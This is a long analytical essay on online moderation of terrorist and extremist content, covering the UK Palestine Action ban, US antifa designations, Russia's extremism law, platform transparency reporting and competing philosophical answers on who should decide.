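The ban passes the test if the relevant feature is serious crime intended to coerce. Both courts found that Palestine Action was trying to intimidate companies into abandoning lawful business, and the injuries in Bristol make it hard to argue that the group endangered only property. The ban fails if the relevant feature is a campaign to hurt or kill people, because Palestine Action's main aim was to damage property and analysts classified more than 99 percent of its actions as something other than terrorism.

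The two courts' disagreement about what to count matters beyond this case. The High Court's approach would require a government to justify each ban by the terrorism a group had committed or was likely to commit. This limits how far the category can spread, because minor offences cannot make up for a shortage of serious ones. Under the Court of Appeal's approach, a few terrorist incidents are enough to make a group eligible for a ban, and the government can then cite hundreds of lesser actions as reasons to impose one.

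Ammori pointed out that the government had not banned other disruptive groups, such as Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, or an animal-rights campaign that caused about £1 million of damage. The Court of Appeal answered that the government had not assessed any of these as being concerned in terrorism. It also noted that the animal-rights group had stopped its activities in 2014, and that Ammori had no evidence that the other groups had committed offences within the legal definition. In the court's view, a group that officials have never assessed as terrorist is not comparable with one that they have. Ammori's comparison therefore does not prove unequal treatment, but it shows how much depends on the government's own assessment.

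The evidence that the government wanted to silence an opponent is weak. In their advice, officials focused on the damage to defence companies, and the government did not ban criticism of Israel or of its own policy. Under national police guidance from August 2025, disagreeing with the ban does not count as supporting the group. But officials also presented the power to prosecute supporters as an advantage. A government can find that power useful without having a partisan motive, and a later government could use it against a different movement.

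### What a filter would have to distinguish

Examples in the police guidance show how difficult the rule is to automate. The table lists four statements, three based on the guidance and one on the protesters' signs, alongside the result of a simple search for the group's name.

| Statement | Does it support the group? | Would a search for the name find it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Shut down Elbit Systems" | No | No |
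| "Stop genocide, free Gaza" | No | No |
| "The ban on Palestine Action is wrong" | No | Yes |
| "I support Palestine Action" | Yes | Yes |

A search for the name cannot distinguish between the last two statements. A classifier might, but it could make new mistakes with the first two. Many people who support the group also use slogans about Elbit and genocide, so a classifier trained on their posts could treat those slogans as signs of support. A language model with the police guidance in its instructions would probably classify all four statements correctly. It would be more likely to misclassify a photograph of a defendant captioned "Heroes", because the meaning depends on who posted it and for whom.

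Whether someone has committed the offence depends on their awareness of the risk and their intended audience as well as their words, so even a perfect reading of the words would not settle it. The person who praised a hunger striker's courage in the earlier example might have been admiring an individual, criticising the prison or promoting the group. A jury could hear evidence about the person's intent, which a platform that follows the bypass strategy would never have to consider.

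Soon after the ban took effect, digital-rights groups and academics warned Ofcom, Meta, Alphabet, X and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, that platforms might mistake support for Palestine, or opposition to the ban, for support for Palestine Action. Open Rights Group's *Implementation of Palestine Action proscription on social media* contains the warning and ten questions, including whether Ofcom would explain the difference to platforms and assess the effects of companies removing more than the law requires, and whether companies would remove posts worldwide or only in Britain.

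Whether a company removes content worldwide is especially important for drift, because serious property damage without danger to life is not terrorism in every country. A company that enforced a British ban everywhere would apply it to people whose own parliaments never approved it. An American terrorist designation by itself puts a group in Meta's strictest tier, but a British ban does not, although Meta can still block posts in Britain that break British law.

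Two weeks after the High Court's ruling, many of the same people wrote again. Open Rights Group's *High Court ruling on Palestine Action ban and online censorship* (2026) put four questions to Ofcom. The signatories asked whether platforms should continue removing posts that support Palestine Action, and whether any new safety duties introduced during the appeal would treat such posts as terrorist content. They also asked whether platforms would have to restore removed posts and dismantle algorithms that suppressed them if the government lost the appeal, and whether Ofcom expected platforms to remove posts for Europeans as well as for people in Britain.

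The first of these questions has a partial legal answer. Because the ban stayed in force, explicit support could still be illegal, and a platform that found such a post still had a legal reason to remove it. If the Supreme Court overturns the ban, a company can delete the group's name from its list in minutes. Restoring posts would be harder, because the company would have to find those it had removed since July 2025 and check whether they broke any other rule. It would also have to correct the labels it had used to train its classifiers. The court case is between Ammori and the Home Secretary, so a judgment in Ammori's favour would not by itself order any platform to do this.

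The February letter also reports an "escalation in content removals" on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the use of algorithms to hide posts about Palestine, but gives no count. A higher total would not prove the complaint, because explicit support for the group became illegal overnight and removals would have increased somewhat even if platforms had applied the law perfectly. A better measure would be how many posts platforms removed for opposing the ban or criticising Elbit, compared with removals of similar posts before July 2025. Without such figures, the premise that automation catches similar speech is plausible but unproven in this case. There is better evidence from other cases, such as when Instagram hid a hashtag about the Al-Aqsa Mosque because it resembled the name of an armed group.

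### The United States and "antifa"

American law makes it harder to ban a domestic movement. Congress has created a procedure for listing foreign terrorist organisations but none for domestic ones, and the First Amendment protects people who merely praise a violent group.

On 22 September 2025, President Trump signed an order designating antifa a "domestic terrorist organization". Antifa, short for "anti-fascist", is a loose movement with no central leadership or membership list. Three days later, Trump issued NSPM-7, a memorandum on domestic terrorism and organised political violence. It cited recent attacks, including the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and directed federal investigators to pursue networks behind political violence. It also described themes common among the perpetrators, including "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" and hostility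 to traditional views on family, religion and morality.

Investigating people who plan murders keeps the category tied to violence. The list of themes is more worrying, because millions of peaceful people oppose capitalism or hold unconventional views about the family. The memorandum did not make those opinions illegal, but if investigators or software treated them as warning signs, the category would begin to cover people who share a killer's opinions but are not violent. A classifier that relies on a proxy makes the same kind of mistake. It would produce many false alarms here, because only a small minority of the people who hold these opinions are violent.

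The domestic order has no direct equivalent to Britain's offence of expressing support, and a student in Ohio can legally wear an antifa badge. The State Department does have legal powers over foreign groups, however, and in November 2025 it designated four European organisations, including Antifa Ost in Germany, accusing them of violent attacks.

These foreign listings matter more for platforms than the domestic order. Because Meta imports the two American terrorism lists, its written policy covers the four European groups. It does not automatically cover antifa as a whole, because the domestic order did not put the movement on either list. This follows from Meta's policy and does not show that the company has changed any filter. If Meta did add the groups' names to a filter, it would need to ensure that "Antifa Ost" did not become a rule against the word "antifa", which appears in many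 lawful posts, including posts by people who dislike the movement.

The four groups also fit the category better than the movement does, because a small organisation that attacks people for political reasons shares the feature that justified the lists. The movement is a label that anyone can adopt, and there is no way to tell which of the people using it have anything to do with violence.

### Russia's extremism law

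Russia's 2002 law against extremist activity covered stirring up social discord only if it was connected with violence or calls for violence. Legislators deleted that condition in 2007. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, criticised the change in 2012 and recommended that violence be an essential element of the definition.

The broader wording allowed a Moscow court in June 2021 to ban opposition leader Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation and his network of regional offices as extremist. These organisations had investigated officials' wealth and campaigned in elections. The same wording allowed Russia's Supreme Court to ban what it called the "international LGBT movement" in November 2023. There is no organisation of that name with members or leaders, so people could not know in advance who belonged to it or what would count as taking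 part.

Both bans fail the test for a justified update, because neither an election campaign nor a rainbow flag has anything in common with the violence that might warrant exceptional treatment. The ban on Navalny's network also supports the premise that governments gain from labelling opponents extremist, since the network had been one of the main organised challenges to the people in power.

Russia and Britain are not equivalent. Ammori could argue her case before independent judges and win, the British courts published their reasoning, and people remain free to campaign against the ban. Russia's example is a warning about what can happen when a definition no longer requires violence and judges do not restrain the government. It is also a warning to any company that applies official lists automatically, because a filter can match "LGBT movement" to a government list as easily as "Islamic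 State".

Companies can refuse to apply such a definition, but a government may be able to punish them for it. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram, and a Moscow court declared Meta's activities extremist. Meta's refusal to follow Russian rules protected its users abroad, but most people in Russia lost ordinary access to its platforms.

### What has slowed the drift

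British courts have so far done more to define the ban's limits than to stop it. The High Court took seven months to rule, and the Supreme Court heard the final appeal sixteen months after the ban began. The ban stayed in force throughout. If Ammori wins, the ruling will come too late for anyone who kept quiet in the meantime. But judges at every level have insisted that people may share a banned group's aims without supporting the group. That distinction protects most of the speech that campaigners worry about, as long as police and platforms observe it.

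Parliament was a weaker check. It approved the ban within four days of receiving the order, in a vote that also covered two other groups. In the United States, the most effective legislative check has been that Congress never created a domestic list, so a presidential order against antifa does not make support for the movement a crime. The First Amendment would also make such an offence very difficult to defend in court. Neither protection binds a private company that bans the same speech under its own rules.

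In Russia, the legislature widened the definition of extremism and the courts applied it to the opposition. The European Court of Human Rights used to provide some outside review, but the Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022, and the court cannot hear complaints about later events.

Company policies have slowed this spread where they let people discuss listed groups, which Meta's relaxed rules now allow more than before. They have done less to control which groups are listed. When a company imports American designations automatically, no employee has to check whether a new name belongs on the list. Meta could review each new listing before changing its filters, and apply a disputed ban only in the country that imposed it. It might still have to remove some posts there, but a minister's borderline decision would not restrict users in other countries.

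## What transparency reports reveal and omit

To find out whether platforms removed posts that merely opposed the ban on Palestine Action, a reader would need figures that separate those posts from ones that explicitly supported the group. Companies and governments publish moderation figures in transparency reports. Rogers recounts that Google released the first in 2010 and that Twitter and Facebook followed within three years. European law now requires several kinds of report. Most reports still count removals without letting readers tell how many were justified.

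### What a reader would need

Suppose a platform announces that it removed 50,000 terrorist posts last year. To interpret that figure, a reader would need the platform's definition of terrorist content, because a rule against praise covers many posts that a rule against incitement does not. The reader would also need to know who flagged the posts, since a police request raises different questions from a user's complaint, and which tool found them, since hash matching and classifiers make different mistakes. Error rates would need to be reported for each language and region, because a low global average can include a high rate in Palestinian Arabic. Figures on appeals and reinstatements would show whether the platform corrects any of its mistakes.

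The table compares the main reporting schemes against this list. Articles 7 and 8 of the EU's regulation on terrorist content cover reports by hosts and national authorities. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a broader EU law, requires regular reports from platforms and a public database of their individual decisions. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, runs a voluntary questionnaire for companies on terrorist and violent extremist content.

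| Scheme | Definition | Who flagged the post | Tool | Errors by language or region | Appeals and reinstatements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 7, hosts | The law's, but companies often use their own | Orders, but not referrals | Described | No | Partly |
| Article 8, authorities | The law's | Orders only | Only for specific measures | No | Formal challenges only |
| DSA reports | Shared categories, but companies' own rules | Orders, notices or the platform itself | Use of automation | Official EU languages only | Yes |
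| DSA database | A category, often a vague one | A notice or the platform itself | Whether automated | No | No |
| OECD questionnaire | Each company's own | If the company answers | If the company answers | No common measure | If the company answers |
| GIFCT's annual report | Published criteria | No | Hash matching | No | No |
| Meta's own reports | A public policy with an unpublished list | Software or users | Share found by software | No | Global totals |

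Article 7, as published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires a host to count the items it removed because of orders or specific measures. For everything else, the host need only provide "information about" how it finds and removes terrorist content. It could therefore comply without reporting how many items it removed under its own rules, though these removals are the vast majority on large platforms.

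The DSA reports come closest to the full list. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, they now use a common template that breaks the data down by type of content, member state and month. Services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must report twice a year, and they published their first reports in this format in February 2026. The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT (as a search engine) to this group in August, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026).

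The DSA also requires the largest platforms to report how accurate their automated tools are in each official language of the EU. Critics of Arabic moderation have wanted a figure like this for years, but Arabic is not an official EU language, so a company can comply without publishing an error rate for it.

The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) argues that the template lets outsiders compare platforms and check their reports against the database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci did this for eight large platforms in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), using 630 million database entries from the second half of 2025. They found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency or completeness at every platform. On a typical day, X's entries arrived about 31 days after the decisions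 they described, and TikTok's about 18 days after. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

Google blamed the wrong user count on unclear guidance and the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices. YouTube's removal figures may still be right, but readers are much less likely to spot a mistake in them. Trujillo and colleagues also cite earlier research in which X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation, but described their decisions as not fully automated in their database entries.

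Better data entry would fix those problems but not the more basic one, which is that each entry describes a decision without including or linking to the post. If a platform logged the photograph of the hunger striker as terrorist content, an outsider would see the category, the date and whether software was involved, but not that the picture showed a prisoner.

GIFCT explains why members delete hashes from the shared database but does not report how many they delete for each reason. Members may have reviewed an old decision, received an objection from another member, learned something new about the content, or no longer have the original file. Counts of deletions after a review or an objection would be one of the few public signs of how often the labels are wrong. GIFCT also requires its members to publish transparency reports, but the reports need only include "numbers of takedowns in general",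 so a company can qualify for membership without publishing a separate figure for terrorism.

### What the usual figures mean

Companies like to publish their proactive rate, the share of removed posts that software found before any user reported them. Zuckerberg's 99 percent was a proactive rate, and a rate that high is possible even when most removals are mistakes.

Suppose two platforms each remove 10,000 posts as terrorist content, and on each one software finds 9,900 of them before any user does. Both have a proactive rate of 99 percent. Independent reviewers then recheck every removal and find that 9,500 of the posts on the first platform broke its rules, but only 2,000 of those on the second did. If the second platform lowered its threshold and its software mistakenly removed another 10,000 harmless posts, its proactive rate would even rise, to 99.5 percent.

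Reinstatement figures are more informative, but they reflect only some of the errors. Before the second platform lowered its threshold, 8,000 of the 10,000 posts it removed were harmless. Suppose the owners of 900 of these appeal, along with the owners of 100 posts that did break the rules, and the company restores 300 of the harmless posts. The company can truthfully report that it reinstated only 3 percent of what it removed, and a critic can say that 30 percent of appeals succeeded. Both figures are far below the real error rate of 80 percent.

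The 300 reinstatements mean that the platform wrongly removed at least 300 posts, unless it restored some of them by mistake or because it had since relaxed the rule. The true number of wrongful removals could be far higher, because many people never appeal and some cannot.

The number of reinstatements also depends on how easy it is to appeal. Meta has committed to making it easier for Facebook and Instagram users in the EU to report illegal posts and challenge moderation decisions (European Commission, *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*; Euronews, *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules*, 3 December 2026). If the changes work, more people will appeal and Meta will probably reinstate more posts, even if its moderation is no worse than before. Its proactive rate might also fall, because users would report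 more posts before the software found them.

Appeals are more useful as a warning than as a measure of error. One company told FRA that it investigates sudden rises in removals or appeals, which may mean it is removing too much or users are behaving differently. Few outsiders could do the same with an annual total, since a one-week spike in one language would barely change it.

Governments prefer to cite the share of removal orders that hosts obey. Like the proactive rate, this figure doesn't measure whether officials judged the content correctly, because hosts have to obey even mistaken orders.

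### The missing referrals

FRA found that the reports Article 8 requires from national authorities contain basic information about removal orders but nothing about referrals. According to Commission counts reported by The Brussels Times, referrals made up about 98 percent of the roughly 193,000 requests that authorities made to remove terrorist content between July 2023 and October 2026. The national reports therefore leave out nearly all recorded requests.

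In 2023, national authorities sent 329 orders and 35,164 referrals through Europol's PERCI system, according to FRA. These totals cover only recorded requests, so they would not include a concern that an official raised with a company at a meeting.

Some authorities publish more than they have to. Germany's reports include the number of referrals and how often platforms acted on them, and Spain's include the type of terrorism and the companies contacted. These reports show that disclosure is practical, but readers cannot compare countries when other authorities publish only the minimum.

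FRA found that companies use different definitions of terrorist content, and that many of their transparency reports do not separate posts the companies found themselves from posts that authorities referred to them. Some put terrorist material into broader categories such as "public security" or "violent content". Telegram appears to have received the most removal orders in 2024, but people needed a Telegram account to request and read its report.

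If a police officer refers the post admiring the hunger striker to Meta, and Meta removes it under its own rules, the officer's government does not have to report the referral, and Meta can count the removal as ordinary enforcement. The government's report and Meta's report would both be accurate, but readers could not tell that the police had been involved.

Different definitions also make it risky to add companies' figures together, or even to compare one company's figures over time. For example, when the United States listed Mexican cartels as terrorist organizations in 2025, Meta's count of terrorist content could have risen even if users had posted the same things as the year before.

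FRA recommends that authorities report their referrals, that Europol's statistics on PERCI become public, and that companies use shared categories and give separate figures for the EU. The first two would take fairly little work, because PERCI already holds the data. Shared categories would be harder, since a company would have to sort its removals under a common definition as well as its own rules. Without them, two companies could report similar removal figures even though one has a broader rule and the other has more violations.

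### What secrecy protects

Companies and police have good reasons to keep some information secret. A propagandist with the hash database could edit a banned video and test it in private until it no longer matched. If he knew the exact words or scores that triggered removal, he could write posts that stayed just below the threshold. Publishing an order could also reveal that the police are watching an account. Rogers, who argues for much more transparency, accepts that companies should not publish so much that people can exploit it.

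These arguments justify keeping the hashes, the exact thresholds and the details of current investigations secret, but not withholding every error rate. Knowing that 20 percent of a filter's flags in Arabic are mistaken would not help anyone disguise a bombing video. The share of terrorist posts that the filter misses in each language is more sensitive, because it could show propagandists where the filter is weakest. A company could publish its rate of mistaken flags for each language and give its miss rates only to regulators and auditors.

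The argument that disclosure could harm investigations is strongest for individual orders, and the EU regulation already allows for it. An authority can forbid a host to tell a user about a removal for up to six weeks, and can extend the ban by another six if secrecy is still justified. Authorities must also leave out of their annual reports anything that could harm an investigation or national security. The law normally lets a user learn within three months that her post was removed, so it is hard to see why the annual number of referrals should stay secret.

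Europol's conduct also suggests that some detail is safe to publish. At FRA's request, it provided figures, which FRA then published, showing that about 84 percent of the orders sent through PERCI by March 2025 concerned jihadist content and about 13 percent right-wing content. The regulation encourages authorities to send Europol copies of their orders so that it can analyse the types of content in an annual report. Europol could publish the same breakdown for referrals, which are far more numerous and therefore less likely to point to a particular investigation.

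Breaking the figures down by individual group carries more risk. If a small country reported one order about an obscure organisation, the organisation's members might work out which of their accounts the police had found. The country could avoid this by giving a range, such as "fewer than ten", or by combining several years' figures. Neither precaution is necessary for a group such as Islamic State, whose members already assume the police are looking for them.

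### Audits, researchers and outside tests

The DSA requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. The Commission and a board of national regulators drew on these audits for their first report on the risks that platforms pose to society, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. Agence Europe, a news service covering the EU, called the report's conclusions "accommodating" because it listed many serious risks but judged the platforms' measures against them effective.

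Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act assess whether a company meets its legal obligations, so they are a poor way to find out how many posts a platform wrongly removes. A company can have a proper complaints procedure and still misread Arabic posts. BSR's review of Meta came closer to providing that information, but without its underlying numbers, outsiders could not check how large the difference was in Meta's treatment of Arabic and Hebrew posts, or whether it later shrank.

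Other error rates have become public only through leaks. One is the disputed 77 percent error rate for Arabic posts on Facebook, which *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) cites at the start of its case for more accountability. A published audit would have given both sides of that dispute better evidence.

Researchers could do some of this work themselves. The DSA gives them a right to request data from the largest platforms, but Trujillo and colleagues cite research showing that researchers have faced substantial barriers in using it. Trujillo and colleagues found the delays and contradictions using public data alone, but they could not have found wrongful removals the same way because they did not have the posts themselves.

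Removed posts often still exist. The EU regulation requires hosts to keep content for six months if they removed it because of an order or specific measures. They may use these copies only for appeals, court cases and terrorism investigations. If legislators added independent audits to that list, reviewers who knew the posts' language could recheck a random sample and calculate a real error rate. The posts contain personal data, so reviewers would have to work in a secure setting and publish only the totals. The sample would leave out posts that hosts had removed under their own rules, unless the law required hosts to keep those too.

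Outsiders can also test a platform. In an exercise under the EU's code of conduct on hate speech, monitors sent TikTok 362 notices, of which 241 counted as valid. Digital Policy Alert records that TikTok removed 83.8 percent of the posts reported through designated channels and 67.7 percent of those reported through ordinary ones. TikTok might take reports from designated channels more seriously, or the people who use those channels might send better reports.

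The test measured only hate speech that TikTok failed to remove. To test for wrongful removal, monitors could collect clearly lawful posts about a conflict, such as news reports and criticism of a ban, and record how many the platform took down within a month. They would need to include posts in several languages and agree in advance on which ones were lawful. This would not reveal the platform's overall error rate, but repeating the test could show whether its treatment of such posts was improving.

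Publishing counts by designated group would help most with cases like Palestine Action. A platform could report each month how many posts it removed for supporting the group, how many of those it restored, and how many the police had flagged. Somebody would still have to read a sample of the removed posts to learn whether the platform had also removed posts opposing the ban.

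## Who should decide: competing answers under value pluralism

People who know all the facts still disagree about whether supporting Palestine Action should count as extremism. Better figures could show how many posts a platform removed for supporting the group, but they couldn't settle that question. Someone still has to decide, and the main options are national governments, international human rights law, the platforms, whatever most states can agree on, and users.

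### Disagreement without relativism

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued for value pluralism, the view that there are many real values, that they often conflict, and that none always outranks the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* contrasts this with monism, the belief that every real question has one true answer and that all the true answers fit together. For Berlin, liberty can conflict with public order, and mercy with justice, even when nobody has misunderstood either value. He also thought there was no common scale for weighing them. A rule against praising a banned group may prevent some recruitment but also silence some mourners, and there is no formula for deciding how much prevented recruitment would justify silencing them.

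Pluralism differs from relativism, which Berlin compared to a difference over coffee, where I like mine white, you like yours black, and there is nothing more to discuss. A relativist might talk about human sacrifice the same way. Berlin rejected relativism because he thought people share enough to understand one another's values and to condemn some things together, such as slavery and the Nazi gas chambers. A pluralist can therefore condemn the Christchurch massacre without hesitation.

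Two people who agree about the Christchurch mosque shootings may disagree about activists who smash machines at an arms factory. One may care most about settling disputes peacefully, and the other about the people the weapons would kill. They may also disagree about whether people under occupation are justified in shooting at soldiers, or about a preacher who says wives must obey their husbands, a case in which religious liberty conflicts with equality.

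People can lack a general ranking of values and still have good reasons for a decision in a particular case, which is how Berlin thought they should proceed. His view therefore need not end up as relativism, though some critics think it does because a choice between values that nobody can rank looks arbitrary. Berlin also held that the first public obligation is to avoid extremes of suffering. That supports a firm rule against celebrating massacres, but it does not settle the arguments about sabotage or preaching.

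John Rawls, the American political philosopher, started from how people reason rather than from the nature of values. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he called "reasonable pluralism" a basic feature of democracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason*, this means that deep disagreement persists even when people reason normally under fairly good conditions, so prejudice and selfishness do not fully explain it. Rawls asked what citizens may force on each other when they disagree, a question he could answer without deciding whether one side is right. He answered that the basic rules of political life must be justifiable to everyone they bind.

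### A post that three countries treat differently

Suppose an armed group fought a dictatorship, then won an election and now governs its home country. A neighbouring country still bans it as a terrorist organisation because its fighters once bombed a railway station there. A third country has never banned it. A nurse who moved from the home country to the third country posts, "They've opened forty clinics in two years. I'm proud of them." People in all three countries can read her post.

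A platform could remove the post worldwide, block it only in the country with the ban, leave it up with a warning label, or do nothing.

The United States sanctions Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which is part of the Iranian state. York notes in her Verfassungsblog article that American platforms can't host the Guard, but that no law stops people from discussing the merits of its role in Iranian society. She writes that companies such as Facebook and Google have nevertheless taken a hard line on groups like it.

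### Each country's law

National law has the most democratic legitimacy, at least in a democracy. Voters choose the legislators, live with the consequences of an attack, and can challenge a bad ban in court, as Huda Ammori did. Under this answer, the platform blocks the nurse's post only in the country with the ban, and only if the law there covers praise.

Many countries, however, use such laws against their critics. Kaye (2018), then the UN's independent expert on freedom of expression, wrote in *Report of the Special Rapporteur* that broadly worded laws on "extremism" often serve as pretexts for demanding that companies suppress legitimate speech. Blocking content only inside the country does not protect the government's critics there, who need protection most, although defenders of national law can reply that it at least spares readers abroad.

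A company could obey only democracies with independent courts, but its decisions would then rest on its own judgement of governments rather than on national law.

### International human rights law

Kaye proposed that companies use human rights law as their standard instead of national laws or their own interests. Douek (2019) wrote in *New U.N. Report on Online Hate Speech* that the idea had been fairly far from the mainstream before Kaye's report, but that "the ground has shifted" since then.

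The law Kaye had in mind is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that 170 states had ratified when he wrote. It lets a government restrict speech only if the restriction passes three tests:

- **Legality:** a law must set out the restriction precisely enough to separate lawful from unlawful speech. Secret rules fail.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** the government must show that the restriction protects a legitimate interest, or is likely to, and that it burdens speech as little as possible.
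- **Legitimacy:** the interest must be one that the treaty lists, namely other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, or public health or morals.

Kaye wanted companies to write these tests into their own rules. Meta's unpublished list of dangerous organisations would be hard to reconcile with the first test. He also noted that a restriction protecting public morals should not rest on a single tradition, a safeguard that a pluralist would welcome.

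The three tests do not establish when words become dangerous. For that, lawyers often turn to the *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), which experts adopted after workshops run by the UN human rights office (OHCHR). It concerns incitement to national, racial or religious hatred, not terrorism, but moderators face a similar problem with both. UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center lists six factors that must all be present for a statement to be serious enough to be a crime. The table applies them to the nurse's post and to the same words in a more dangerous setting.

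| Factor | The nurse's post | A more dangerous case |
|---|---|---|
| Context | An ordinary week | Mobs have begun attacking a minority |
| Speaker | A nurse with 200 followers | The group's military commander |
| Intent | Gratitude for clinics | To send supporters into the streets |
| Content and form | Praise for a public service | The same words over a picture of a minority's burning homes |
| Extent | A few hundred readers | Millions of readers |
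| Likelihood of harm, including how soon | Very low | High, possibly that night |

The nurse's post falls far below the threshold of the Rabat test, which makes global removal very hard to justify. The test is for criminal punishment, though, so a platform might still be justified in taking a much milder step, such as adding a warning label.

Critics can fairly object that human rights law often provides a way to argue about a case rather than an answer. The European Court of Human Rights protected the speech at the ETA tribute, while the UK Supreme Court upheld the offence of expressing support for a banned group. The cases involved different facts and laws, but a moderator would struggle to derive one rule from both. Software also cannot reliably judge intent or the likelihood of violence.

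Kaye's proposal is also in tension with his call for governments not to make companies the judges of what people may say, because a company that applied these tests would be making those judgements. His best reply is that companies already moderate speech, and users are better off if companies do it under a public standard that requires reasons. That supports using the tests to review a platform's rules, but not asking a contractor to apply them to every post.

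### The platform

A company can write one rule for everyone, correct it quickly, and say no to a government. Companies can also make different choices, which a pluralist might see as an advantage. For example, a forum run by pacifists could ban all praise of armed struggle, and a forum for military historians could allow it. Rawls applied his demand for justification to constitutional questions and basic justice, so on his view neither forum would owe outsiders much explanation.

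That is harder to accept from a company with billions of users. Kaye described the big platforms as "enigmatic regulators" whose rules are unclear and inconsistent. Tech Against Terrorism's *Module 5* warns that the lists of terrorist groups that platforms compile may be arbitrary and lack proper procedures. The platform could remove the nurse's post worldwide because it had copied her neighbour's list, and she might never learn the reason.

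Kaye proposed that companies publish their decisions as a kind of case law, and that an independent "social media council", modelled on press councils, hear complaints about the whole industry. This would make platforms more predictable, but someone would still have to choose the standard the council applied.

### What most states agree on

A platform could instead count as extremist only what most states already condemn, such as killing civilians to terrorise a population. No single government could then use the category against its own opponents. The nurse's post would stay up everywhere, because the three countries do not agree about the group.

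However, governments tend to agree on definitions of extremism that suit them. They have little reason to include violence by their own armies, or by groups they would rather not sanction. The best reply is that shared condemnation only has to serve as a minimum. Platforms could remove worldwide what nearly every state condemns and treat everything else more cautiously.

An attempt to find common ground can end up combining every company's objections. If five companies each add whatever they consider terrorist to a shared database, it will contain everything that any one of them considers terrorist, even if the other four disagree. In a letter published by APC, one of the signatories, fifteen rights groups raised a related fear that GIFCT's database would create a "lowest-common-denominator definition" and a false impression of global consensus. GIFCT's later taxonomy limits what members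 can add, but one member can still add a file without the others' agreement.

### Users and communities

Platforms could also let readers decide. Kaye supported muting and blocking tools, as well as closed groups that moderate themselves, partly because such groups give people room to test unpopular ideas. A platform could go further and let readers subscribe to a filter from an organisation they trust. Survivors of the railway bombing could then hide praise for the group without hiding it from the nurse's cousins.

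This arrangement is the most pluralist of the five because nobody has to accept anyone else's ranking of values. But a filter only restricts what its own user sees, so it doesn't protect potential victims from someone who wants bomb-making instructions and leaves it off. Supporters can answer that users should choose their filters on top of a minimum standard that applies to everyone, as Kaye proposed for closed groups. On this view, filters are suitable for offensive preaching and political praise, but not for instructions for an attack.

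### The five answers compared

| Who decides | Remove the nurse's post worldwide? | Block it where the group is illegal? | Add a warning label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country's law | No | Yes, if the law covers praise | Only where a law requires it |
| Human rights law | No | Only if the block passes all three tests | Possibly, as a milder measure |
| The platform | If its rules say so | If its rules say so | If its rules say so |
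| What most states agree on | No | No | No |
| Users and communities | No | No | For readers who choose one |

Only the platform's own rules could lead to worldwide removal here. A local block is easier to defend because readers in the other two countries can still see the content.

Whether a label is a neutral compromise depends on its wording. A platform that writes "This post praises a terrorist group" takes the neighbouring country's side. People in all three countries could accept "Some countries ban this group" as fact, whatever they think of the ban.

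### When the government is the one criticised

Suppose the nurse changes her mind and writes that the governing party jails striking doctors, and her home government declares the post extremist. A platform that enforced every country's law worldwide would have to remove her earlier praise because of her neighbour's ban and her criticism because of her own government's, so hardly anyone could say anything about the party there.

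National law is the weakest answer when a user's post accuses her own government, because the government also writes the definition of extremism. Independent courts can help, but her country may not have any. A platform may resist the government, though it risks losing access to the country, as Meta did in Russia. User filters work only until the government orders the platform to take the post down for everybody.

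Human rights law offers a stronger basis for resisting repressive governments. It requires a government to demonstrate that a restriction is necessary, and Kaye would let states restrict content only through an order from an independent court. These standards cannot force a repressive government to comply, but they give a company a reason to refuse its demands that does not depend on supporting the opposition. Kaye argued that companies are in a stronger position when they follow the same standards themselves, and a company with secret rules is badly placed to object to a government's secret order.

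A definition based on what most states agree on would also protect her, as long as other governments had no interest in silencing her. It would less reliably protect someone who called for overthrowing governments in general.

### Can a fair procedure satisfy the losers?

Whichever answer a platform adopts, some people will think it has drawn the line in the wrong place. Under public reason, the rule can be justified without their actual consent if they have good reason to accept it, even if they dislike it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* explains that theorists turned to hypothetical consent because they wanted to justify uses of power that contradict what people actually want.

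A fair procedure can supply some of those reasons. If the neighbouring country blocks the nurse's post, she has more reason to accept the decision when she could read the rule beforehand, answer the case against her, and appeal to someone other than the minister who banned the group. She also needs some assurance that the country would treat a group it liked the same way. She could then think the ban was mistaken without thinking the country had simply silenced her.

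A weak point in this argument is that theorists usually require rules to be justifiable only to reasonable people. If officials treat everyone who defends the group as unreasonable, they no longer owe its defenders a justification, and the disputed definition becomes grounds for dismissing objections to it. A procedure can avoid this only if people remain free to challenge the definition. British police guidance preserves that freedom for opponents of the ban on Palestine Action.

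A fair procedure also can't make up for every loss. A hearing does not undo the loss for a mother who couldn't use the word she would have chosen to mourn her son. A good procedure is a more persuasive justification when a later decision can undo the harm, as with a label or a local block, than when a platform has deleted the only copy of a video.

### GIFCT's attempt

GIFCT has tried to build a procedure of this kind. Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021) concluded in *Human Rights Assessment*, which BSR carried out for GIFCT, that defining terrorist content "properly resides with governments". But they also recommended that GIFCT develop a common understanding of such content, based on behaviour instead of groups, partly to push back against governments' overbroad definitions. These positions are compatible if governments make the law and GIFCT remains free to criticise it, but it is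 still unclear whose view a company should follow when it has to act.

GIFCT (2022) then adopted a human rights policy that divides the responsibility. States must protect human rights when they draw up lists of terrorists, companies must respect those rights when they moderate, and GIFCT describes itself as often "one step removed" from the harm. That description is fair, since members decide what to remove using the database, but dividing responsibility this way also lets each participant blame another.

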